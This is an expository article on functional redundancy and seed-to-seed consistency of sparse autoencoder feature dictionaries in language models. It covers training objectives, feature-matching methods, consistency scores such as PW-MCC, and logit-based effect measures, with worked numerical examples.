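# Functional redundancy among sparse feature dictionaries in language models

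## What a sparse feature dictionary is, and what it means for two features to do the same thing

A sparse feature dictionary is a large set of directions in a neural network's activation space, learned so that a sum of a few of them approximates any one activation vector. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use these dictionaries to break a language model's internal state into parts that a person can inspect, label and edit. They usually get a dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with a single hidden layer, on the model's activations. Features are functionally redundant when several of them do the same thing in the model.

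Researchers study functional redundancy because training rarely produces the same dictionary twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. The runs differed only in the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, yet only 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other run with a similar direction. Whether a feature has such a counterpart doesn't determine whether anything in the other dictionary has the same effect on the model's output.

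### From one token to a sum of features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer computes an update from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds the update to it. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, the vector has 768 coordinates. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same number to every logit does not change these probabilities, so comparisons of logits have to ignore any shift common to all tokens.

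An SAE takes the vector *x* of one token at one chosen layer and rewrites it. In the baseline form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder computes a number for each feature *k*, and the decoder adds the features up:

$$z_k = \max\big(0,\; w_k \cdot (x - b) + \beta_k\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k$$

The number $z_k$ is the feature's code, which says how strongly the feature is active on this token; it is zero on most tokens. The encoder row $w_k$, together with the bias $\beta_k$, determines when the feature becomes active. The decoder direction $d_k$ is the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the product $z_k d_k$ is its contribution. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

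$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of code. The constant λ sets the price. Most recipes also hold each decoder direction at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions, with no change in the reconstruction.

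A two-coordinate toy example shows the trade-off. Suppose *x* = (3, 4.2), all biases are zero, and the dictionary has three features.

| Feature | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Encoder row · *x* | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 1) | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.16 | 5.16 |

Only feature 3 is active, and the reconstruction is 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.096, 4.128). The squared error is 0.0144. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.516, so the loss is 0.5304. Features 1 and 2 could reconstruct *x* exactly, with codes of 3 and 4.2, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.72. Using feature 3 alone gives a lower loss despite the small error.

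Real dictionaries can contain millions of features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty has the known side effect of shrinking the codes of features that should be active. In the toy case, lowering the code of feature 3 from 5.16 to 5.11 cuts the loss from 0.5304 to 0.5279, although the reconstruction gets worse. Several later designs avoid this shrinkage.

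TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues adopted, drop the penalty. They keep the *k* largest codes on each token and set the rest to zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the *n* × *k* largest codes across a batch of *n* tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. They set codes below the threshold to zero and leave codes above it unchanged, and their penalty is based on the number of active features, regardless of their strength. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who introduced this design in *Jumping Ahead*, had to approximate the gradient for the thresholds because the number of active features does not change smoothly.

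Under TopK, a feature is inactive on any token where *k* others in its dictionary score higher. So two dictionaries could contain a feature with the same encoder row and decoder direction and still activate it on different tokens.

Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction term instead. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) choose a series of nested sizes and add up the reconstruction errors from using only the first $m_1$ features, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early features have to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones, which encourages early features to represent general concepts and later ones to represent narrow concepts. Because the method changes the loss, it can be combined with any of the activation rules above. They used it with BatchTopK on Google's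 Gemma 2 2B.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique with no sparsity rule, as a comparison. PCA finds perpendicular directions in order of how much of the data's variance they capture. It can never return more directions than the vector has coordinates, and nearly all of them are used to describe every token. But PCA doesn't depend on a random starting point, so two runs on the same data give the same components up to sign, unless some components tie in variance.

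End-to-end dictionaries keep the sparsity penalty but change what the SAE is trained to match. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) feed the SAE's reconstruction into the rest of the model and train the SAE to keep the output probabilities close to the original ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, measures how close they are. They chose this target because a feature can matter a lot for reconstruction error but barely affect the model's predictions. They acknowledge that the reconstruction may produce the right output through computations in the later layers that the model does not normally use, so a second version of their loss also penalises differences from the original activations in those layers.

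### Why two runs give different dictionaries

Some of the difference between runs is only in how the features are numbered, because their order is arbitrary. Shuffling an SAE's encoder rows, encoder biases and decoder directions in the same way leaves every reconstruction unchanged, but feature 12 may become feature 4,071. Matching each feature of one dictionary to a feature of the other removes this difference.

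The loss is a more serious source. It is not convex, so training from different starting points can settle at many different local minima, and a number of them may be about equally good. Suppose that some property of the text places activations evenly around a circle in a plane, and that a dictionary uses four directions to represent that plane, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Turning all four encoder rows and decoder directions by 45 degrees changes neither the average reconstruction error nor the average penalty, because the activations are spread evenly, so the loss is the same for both sets. But each new direction has a cosine of only about 0.71 with the nearest old one, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

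*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes this argument for concepts that lie along curved surfaces in general, where several tilings of the surface can be equally valid and different initializations lead to different ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea in terms of alternative bases, or sets of directions that span the same subspace of activation space.

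Two dictionaries can also differ because one is wider. A wider dictionary can split a punctuation feature into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, or a narrow feature can activate in place of a broad one on some tokens, which researchers call absorption. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size yields a complete list of smallest units. So when a feature has no close counterpart in the second dictionary, its function may be missing there or spread over several features.

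### Same direction, same tokens, same effect

A claim that two features are "the same" can rest on any of three measurements, and they can disagree.

We can compare two features by their direction, their activity, or their effect on the output. The decoder cosine, the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions, is 1 when the features point the same way. To compare activity, we record the codes of both features on a long run of tokens and take the cosine between the two lists, which is 1 when the codes rise and fall in proportion and 0 when the features are never active together. The simplest way to see a feature's effect on the output is ablation, which means subtracting the feature's contribution from the activation, running the later layers, and recording how the logits change. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on apostrophes, the logit for "s", the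 token that completes "let's", fell most.

A feature's measured effect depends on how the activation is edited. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) runs the later layers on the edited reconstruction, which leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation keeps that error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues recommend keeping the error, because comparing the edited reconstruction with the untouched model mixes the feature's effect with the damage from imperfect reconstruction.

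Two features can have the same decoder direction without doing the same thing. For example, feature A from one dictionary and feature B from another might share one exactly. Both dictionaries sit just before the unembedding, and the direction raises the logit of "s" by 0.5 for each unit of code. This example ignores the normalisation step that real models apply at that point. Feature A is active on apostrophes after a name, and feature B is active on apostrophes in contractions.

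| Apostrophe in | Code of A | Code of B | Change in "s" logit when A is gone | Change in "s" logit when B is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| it's | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Tom's | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| let's | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The decoder cosine is 1, but A and B never affect the same token. Removing B instead of A would weaken the contractions and leave the possessives unchanged.

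Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, uses this possibility to check the test itself. The study concerns vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors, but the method also applies to language models. Li copies an SAE, keeps every decoder direction, and shuffles the encoder rows and biases among the features. Each original feature then has a counterpart in the copy with the same decoder direction but different activity. A test of function that passed these pairs would be measuring only direction.

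Li also gives a formula that combines direction and activity. Let *c* be the decoder cosine of two features, ρ the cosine between their codes, and *r* the overall size of the second feature's codes relative to the first's. Take the squared difference between the two contributions, sum it over all tokens, and divide by the squared size of the first feature's contributions. If both decoder directions have length one, the result is

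$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

The 1 and the $r^2$ are the sizes of the two sets of contributions, and the last term is their overlap, which requires the features to share both a direction and tokens. For A and B above, *r* and *c* are 1 and ρ is 0, so the result is 2, the same as for two equally strong features at right angles. Even with equal strength and both cosines at 0.9, the difference is still 0.38 of the first feature's squared size.

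If two features make identical contributions, removing either one is the same edit, so the effect must be the same. Features with nearly identical contributions may have different effects, because the later layers are nonlinear and can magnify a small difference. In principle, two features with different directions can also change the output in the same way if the later layers are insensitive to the difference between them. Measurements at the layer can indicate how likely two features are to have the same effect, but confirming it requires measuring the output.

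### Functional equivalence and functional redundancy

Two features, or two groups of features, are functionally equivalent if the same intervention on each changes the model's output in the same way, within a stated tolerance. The definition includes groups because of splitting, where one broad feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower features in a wider one. For example, removing a broad punctuation feature might have the same effect as removing the wider dictionary's comma, period and question-mark features together, but not the same effect as removing any single feature in that dictionary.

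Li measures output error as the squared distance between the two effects divided by the squared size of the first, and chooses to accept a pair when this error is at most 0.25. A second effect that has the same direction as the first and half its size just passes. The order of the pair matters, because swapping these two effects raises the error to 1.

Whether two features are equivalent also depends on the intervention. Features A and B are not at all equivalent under ablation. If a researcher instead adds a fixed amount of each feature's decoder direction at every token, the effects are identical, because the features share that direction and their encoder rows are not used. A report that two features are equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the intervention.

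Functional redundancy has two senses. Features in different dictionaries can be counterparts, meaning that they are two descriptions of the same activations rather than separate parts of the model. Removing either one has roughly the same effect, so counterparts can be identified by their similar effects. Features within one dictionary can also be backups for each other. Suppose two features are active on the same token, each with a code of 1, and the later layers raise a logit by the sum of the two codes, up to a maximum of 1. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit by 1. Backups can therefore be identified by a joint effect much larger than their separate effects would suggest.

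Both senses matter for any claim that "the model uses feature X". The evidence is typically that X is active on the relevant text and that editing X changes the output, but both facts come from one dictionary and one training run. If independently trained dictionaries contain a feature or group of features with the same effect, there is some evidence that the claim is true of the model. Otherwise, X may be just one of many workable ways to divide up the same activations. Paulo and Belrose take that view of SAE features in general, regarding a dictionary as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

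Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that ablating a feature can change nothing even when the model uses it, because redundant pathways can do the same job. A researcher who sees no change may therefore be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the feature.

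## Finding the counterpart of a feature in another dictionary

Before researchers can compare what features from two dictionaries do, they have to choose which features to pair. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features each have more than a billion possible pairs, and the numbering doesn't show which features correspond. A bad pair can make the dictionaries look more different than they are, because removing two unrelated features will have different effects. Researchers usually match features using only their directions or codes, and test the effects separately.

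### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

The simplest rule matches each feature to its nearest neighbour, the feature in the other dictionary whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with its own. This takes little compute because a single matrix multiplication produces all the cosines. But several features can have the same nearest neighbour.

| Decoder cosine | B1 | B2 | B3 |
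|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A1 and A2 both match to B1, leaving B2 unmatched. The result also depends on which dictionary we start from. If we start from B instead, B1 and B2 both match to A1, leaving A2 unmatched.

One-to-one matching uses every feature once and looks for the pairing with the highest total cosine. Three features allow six pairings. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 0.90 + 0.93 + 0.75 = 2.58. Pairing them in order gives only 2.00, because A2 and B2 have little in common, and the other four pairings give 1.35 or less. So A1 settles for its second choice, at a cost of 0.05, and A2 gets a good match instead of a bad one. (The numbers are for arithmetic only. Real directions with the other cosines in the table would have a cosine of at least 0.41 between A2 and B2, but the best pairing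 would stay the same.)

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one. Its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so doubling the size makes it take about eight times as long. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported in a blog post that matching two SAEs with 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

The Hungarian algorithm gives every feature a partner, whether or not a suitable one exists, so researchers have to add a cutoff to remove bad pairs. It also can't represent splitting, because it pairs a broad feature with at most one of the narrower features that replace it. And a feature like A1 may lose its closest counterpart to another feature, which would make A1 look less reproducible in a later test of its effects. This last problem seems small in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that the algorithm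 gave most features their nearest neighbour anyway, and that the share of features with a good counterpart barely changed when they switched matching rules.

### The encoder check and the 0.7 threshold

Neither rule so far depends on when a feature activates. Paulo and Belrose therefore compute two Hungarian matchings, one from the decoder directions and one from the encoder rows. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. They initialize each SAE's decoder as a copy of its encoder, but the two can diverge during training. Li's SAE copy, which has shuffled encoder rows, would pass a decoder-only test perfectly but fail this one.

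EleutherAI said it chose 0.7 because this threshold excludes over 99% of the features on which the two matchings disagree. In the pair of SAEs it examined, the average cosine was 0.72 for features on which the matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest. The threshold separates two clusters in one experiment and has no direct connection to what the features do.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is also fairly lenient, since it accepts directions up to about 46 degrees apart. The original and turned directions in the earlier circle example would just pass as the same features. By Li's formula, two features with identical codes and a decoder cosine of 0.7 still have contributions that differ by 0.6 of the first feature's squared size.

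Features that pass both checks can still be active on different tokens. To find out, researchers have to run the SAEs on text.

### Matching by activity

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, run the same text through two models, record the codes, and match each feature of one SAE to the feature of the other whose codes correlate most with its own. They needed this rule because they were comparing different models. Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two small models from EleutherAI, have 512 and 768 coordinates in their residual streams, so the cosine between their decoder directions is undefined.

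The two models must split text into the same tokens, or the codes won't line up. The matching rule also allows many-to-one matches, which Lan and colleagues removed. They also removed pairs whose strongest tokens were mostly punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose top five tokens shared no keyword. Usually about 20% of the pairs remained. That figure mainly reflects strict filtering and doesn't measure how many features the models share.

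Matching rare features by correlation takes a lot of text. For the Pythia models, Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens. A feature that is active on 50 tokens in a million would be active once or twice in a sample of that size, so its correlations would be unreliable. However much text is used, the rule ignores directions, so two features that are always active together get a perfect score even if they push the activation in opposite directions.

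Correlation also needs the features to be active on exactly the same tokens. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, relax this requirement. They take the tokens on which a feature is most active and represent the feature by the model's activation vectors at those tokens, each weighted by the feature's code. They then ask how much work it would take to turn one feature's weighted set of points into the other's:

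$$D = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, C_{pq}$$

$C_{pq}$ is the distance between point *p* of the first feature and point *q* of the second, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight that moves from *p* to *q*. The amounts moved out of each *p* must add up to the weight of *p*, and the amounts moved into each *q* must add up to the weight of *q*. The minimum is the Wasserstein distance, and finding it is called the optimal transport problem.

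Suppose one feature has weight 0.6 on "cat" and 0.4 on "dog", and another has 0.5 on "kitten" and 0.5 on "puppy". Let the distance be 1 from cat to kitten and from dog to puppy, and 3 for the other two combinations. The plan that minimizes total weight times distance moves 0.5 from cat to kitten, 0.4 from dog to puppy, and the remaining 0.1 from cat to puppy, for a total of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. These features are never active on the same token, so correlating their activations would show no connection, but the transport distance reflects the similarity of their tokens.

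Cao and colleagues built the optimal transport method to match features between layers, where decoder directions are hard to compare. They had a language model describe both features of each matched pair and judge whether the descriptions were similar. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 58.6% of the pairs matched by optimal transport had similar descriptions, compared with 20.4% of those matched by decoder cosine. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the figures were 68.2% and 66.2%. When they replaced features with their matches, prediction error was almost the same for the two methods in both models, even though optimal transport's matches had more similar descriptions.

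The method solves a small transport problem for every pair of features it considers, and it uses only the tokens that activate each feature most strongly. It returns nearest neighbours, so it can match more than one feature to the same counterpart. The main experiments do not establish how well it works on dictionaries trained with different seeds at the same layer, where decoder cosines are most reliable.

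### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose give the most detailed account of how much SAE features depend on the random seed. In their main experiment, they trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens of text from the Pile. Two seeds shared 42% of their features under the two-matching criterion. Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs on GPT-2, SmolLM and Llama 3 8B, each with its own text dataset. The 131,000-feature SAE on Llama had the lowest overlap between seeds, at 30%.

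EleutherAI's earlier post gave 53%, not 42%, for what appears to be the same experiment, with the same model, layer, width, amount of data and criterion. The later paper doesn't explain the change, so differences of ten percentage points between studies may mean very little.

Many features have no counterpart even when SAEs are trained with several more seeds. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and matched all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of a counterpart in each new run, only about 1% would have none after eight runs. So some features recur in many runs, while others rarely do. As seeds were added, the share of unmatched features fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some features would never have a counterpart,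 at least with a modest number of seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues later estimated each feature's probability of reappearing.

The most frequently active features tended to have counterparts in all the other SAEs, and the rarest had none. But many of the unmatched features were more active than features that all nine SAEs shared.

Some unmatched features are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which text examples would activate it. Features shared by more seeds had better descriptions on average, but the descriptions of some unmatched features also led to accurate predictions. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and predictions from its description were right 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its assigned partner in the other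 SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and an unrelated description.

Wider dictionaries and larger values of *k* (the number of features active per token) lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. Overlap was roughly constant across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

Overlap also depended on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. So did Gated SAEs, which also use an L1 penalty. This fits earlier results from Leask and colleagues and Braun and colleagues, who found that over 90% of features recurred in smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK may be less stable because a tiny change in the input can change which features are in the top *k*, which makes an already non-convex loss harder to optimise.

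### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Many researchers use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, instead of training their own. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. The shared seed is a problem for any study of agreement between dictionaries, and they warn that it probably contributed to the good agreement Balagansky and colleagues found when they used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope features in neighbouring layers.

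Two SAEs with the same shape and seed would normally start with identical weights, so before training, feature 500 in one points in the same direction as feature 500 in the other. If training only partly changes these directions, the two features can still be similar afterward, regardless of the model's activations. Paulo and Belrose do not measure the size of this effect. Counting the features whose match has the same index could help detect it. A random one-to-one pairing gives one such match on average, whatever the dictionary's size, so hundreds would point to the shared starting weights.

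Most studies that compare SAEs trained from different seeds, including Paulo and Belrose's, train every SAE on the same data in the same order. This probably makes their features easier to match. SAEs trained with different data orders as well as different seeds might match less closely.

### PW-MCC and the case for reporting consistency

A percentage of shared features depends on a threshold. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a score that needs none, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It is the average absolute cosine between decoder directions under the best one-to-one matching:

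$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\sigma}\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\!\big(d_i,\, d'_{\sigma(i)}\big)\right|$$

where σ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of the *n* features. In the three-feature example the score is 2.58 / 3 = 0.86. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs. They report that one comparison at 65,536 features took a few hours.

PW-MCC is an average, so the same score can correspond to different numbers of matched features. If every pair has a cosine of 0.80, the PW-MCC is 0.80 and all the features pass a 0.7 threshold. If 70% of the pairs match perfectly and the rest have a cosine of 0.33, the score is the same, but only 70% pass. PW-MCC also uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it counts two opposite directions as a perfect match, even though SAE codes are never negative and such features push the activation in opposite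 ways.

Song and colleagues tested seven kinds of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, 500 million training tokens and three seeds each. TopK reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. Average match quality rose steadily with how often features were active, from 0.51 for those active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million to 0.96 for the most active group. They also asked a language model to rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.71. This shows that the cosine gives information about when features are active, although the model rated only 20 pairs per group.

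In this experiment, TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent kinds of SAE, ahead of the standard ReLU design. The standard SAEs had many rarely active features that matched badly and lowered their average. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking, but the studies differ in model, layer, width and score. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave each kind of SAE its highest PW-MCC, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs at equal sparsity. These differences make it premature to call either design more stable in general.

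Song and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect good results from TopK. If an SAE reconstructs its data perfectly using exactly *k* features at a time, and the data contain enough different combinations of features, then only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scaling of its features. They acknowledge that nobody can check the second condition on a real language model, so they tested the idea on artificial data with 16 known features. Using an SAE of the same size, TopK recovered these features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE.

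Their tests in which the SAE and the data had different numbers of features are more relevant to redundancy. When the SAE had 160 features and the data only 80, each run recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was 0.77. With twice as many features as it needed, each SAE had several acceptable ways to cover the same true feature, and different runs learned different ones. Two accurate dictionaries can therefore have a low consistency score. When the SAE was too small, with 80 features for 800 true ones, the average cosine fell to 0.75 and the PW-MCC to 0.60.

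The case for routine reporting is mostly practical. Labelling features takes a lot of work, and researchers can carry labels over to a new run only if the features recur. Steering and ablation studies also treat a feature as a well-defined object, which is doubtful if the next training run would not produce it. In *Position*, an earlier version of the paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) cite the score of 0.80 against the objection that consistency is out of reach. They accept that single-run features are good enough for exploration, but want measured stability before anyone builds a causal or safety claim on such features. They also respond to the objection that researchers should spend their time on larger mechanisms instead, arguing that a mechanism built from unstable features is hard to verify.

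In the 2026 version, Song and colleagues ask for less. They want researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity when they develop, benchmark or share SAEs, but accept that for a one-off application, compute may be better used for longer training. They also stress that a consistent dictionary can still give a misleading picture of the model. This matters because consistency is easy to achieve by irrelevant means. PCA gives nearly the same components every time, and two SAE runs with the same seed and data would score close to 1. The score is useful for comparing methods whose results could realistically differ between runs, but as a target it needs to be paired with a second measure.

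### Predicting stability from a single run

Measuring consistency requires training the same SAE at least twice, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether one run is enough to predict which features would reappear in another. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each of three values of *k*, and saved them at six points between 50 million and 1 billion training tokens. They call a feature stable if its nearest neighbour in each of the other two runs has a decoder cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, and unstable if neither neighbour does.

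| *k* | Features active often enough to analyse | Stable, as a share of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

These are the values after 1 billion tokens. For *k* = 64 and 128, stability was low at first, then rose rapidly and levelled off. For *k* = 256, it stayed close to zero throughout. Most of that SAE's features had stopped activating, but this explains only part of the gap, since just 16% of the remaining features were stable. Adjusting the threshold to the typical cosines in each dictionary didn't close the gap either. A plausible reason is that 256 active features are so many for a 512-dimensional space that sparsity does little to constrain which directions the SAE learns. Song and colleagues saw a milder effect on artificial data, where recovery was best when *k* equalled the true number of active features and declined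 slowly above it.

To predict stability, Lim and colleagues computed six numbers for each feature from one run: how often it is active, its average code when active, how much the reconstruction worsens without it, the length of its encoder row, its encoder bias, and its neighbour crowding. Neighbour crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They evaluated the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

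All six numbers together reached 0.869 at *k* = 64, compared with 0.816 for crowding alone and 0.610 for activation frequency alone. Frequency added nothing once the other five were in the model. This qualifies the emphasis Song and colleagues put on frequency, and it agrees with Paulo and Belrose's observation that some features activate often but have no match.

Features in crowded regions recurred across runs more often than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected isolated features to be more stable because every run would have to find them, while a crowded region would leave room for different arrangements. A crowded feature might have more chances to pass the threshold with a nearby but different feature, so Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing codes. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a feature and its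 second-best match. In the most crowded regions, the correlation between matched features was even higher, at 0.95. The matched features are therefore active on the same tokens, and the decoder cosine found the right partners.

The predictor also worked on other models. Trained on Pythia-70m, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160m, where a predictor trained on that model's own features scored 0.852. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a predictor trained on GPT-2's own features. Lim and colleagues first had to rescale the six numbers to GPT-2's range, because without this step the predictor did worse than guessing. It transferred poorly between stages of training. A predictor trained at 50 million tokens scored 0.697 at 1 billion.

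Getting the labels still requires training with several seeds once. The scores also exclude doubtful cases: features that matched in one run but not the other, and features that were active fewer than 100 times in the test text. These made up about a fifth of the features on Pythia-160m, and the predictor would probably do worse on those features. Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether matched features play the same causal role.

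### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The 64% reported for Pythia-70m and the 30% reported for Llama 3 8B measure different things, so these studies don't show that features are twice as stable in Pythia-70m.

| Study | Model and dictionary size | Rule | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | One-to-one; encoder and decoder at least 0.7 | One other seed | 30% |
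| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | Same | One other seed | 42% |
| EleutherAI | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | Same | One other seed | 53% |
| EleutherAI | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | Same | At least one of two | 65% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 | Nearest neighbour; decoder at least 0.7 | Both of two | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | One-to-one; decoder, no threshold | Average over pairs of seeds | Mean cosine 0.80 |

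Using more seeds can raise or lower the share of features with a counterpart, depending on whether a feature needs a match in every other run or in just one. Suppose every feature has an independent 60% chance of a counterpart in each new run. Then 60% of features have a counterpart in one other run, 36% have one in both of two runs, and 84% have one in at least one of the two. Real features are less independent than this, so the spread is smaller, but it still appears in EleutherAI's two rows, where the same SAE has 53% or 65% shared features depending on whether a third run also counts.

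Other choices also affect the measured overlap. A decoder-only test is easier to pass than one that also checks the encoder, and more pairs pass at a lower threshold. Overlap also rises with training, and the dictionaries in the three Pythia studies were trained on anywhere from 500 million to 8 billion tokens. The percentage can also depend on the denominator. Lim and colleagues' figure for *k* = 256 is 3.4% of all features, but about 16% of the features that are ever active.

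## Measuring an effect through the output logits

After matching two features, researchers compare how intervening on each one changes the model's output. The result depends on how they summarise each change, because some measures record only its size, others only its direction, and others only its effect on one or two tokens.

### One intervention, one vector

The effect of an ablation at one position in the text is the vector of new logits minus the original logits, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so one ablation gives about 50,000 numbers at each position.

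We need to centre the vectors of logit changes before comparing them, because a shift common to all logits can dominate any measure based on distances or angles. Gao and colleagues remove this shift by subtracting the median logit change at each position.

Suppose a vocabulary has only five tokens, and we remove feature A of one dictionary and, separately, feature B of another.

| Logit change | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
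|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A removed | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B removed | −1.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B removed, plus 3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The first two rows already have a median of 0, and the cosine between them is about 0.96. The squared distance between them is 0.45 and the squared length of A's vector is 5.25, so the output error is about 0.09. The third row gives the same probabilities as the second, but without centring, its cosine with A's vector is −0.22 and its output error is 52.05 / 5.25, or about 9.9. Subtracting its median of 3 makes it identical to the second row.

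Subtracting the mean also removes the shift. In this example it gives a cosine of 0.98 and an output error of 0.05, so a study should state which kind of centring it uses. Subtracting the median suits effects concentrated on a few tokens, because it leaves the unaffected tokens at zero.

### Direct and full effects

A feature in the residual stream can change the logits directly, through the unembedding matrix, and indirectly, through later layers that take the feature's contribution as input and change their own updates in response. We can calculate the direct effect by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number per vocabulary token without running the model on any text. The full effect includes both, and measuring it requires running the later layers.

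The direct effect is only approximate, even for the first route. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that logits measure a component's additive contribution only if we ignore the normalisation before the output. Normalisation rescales the whole vector, so removing one feature slightly changes how much every other feature contributes.

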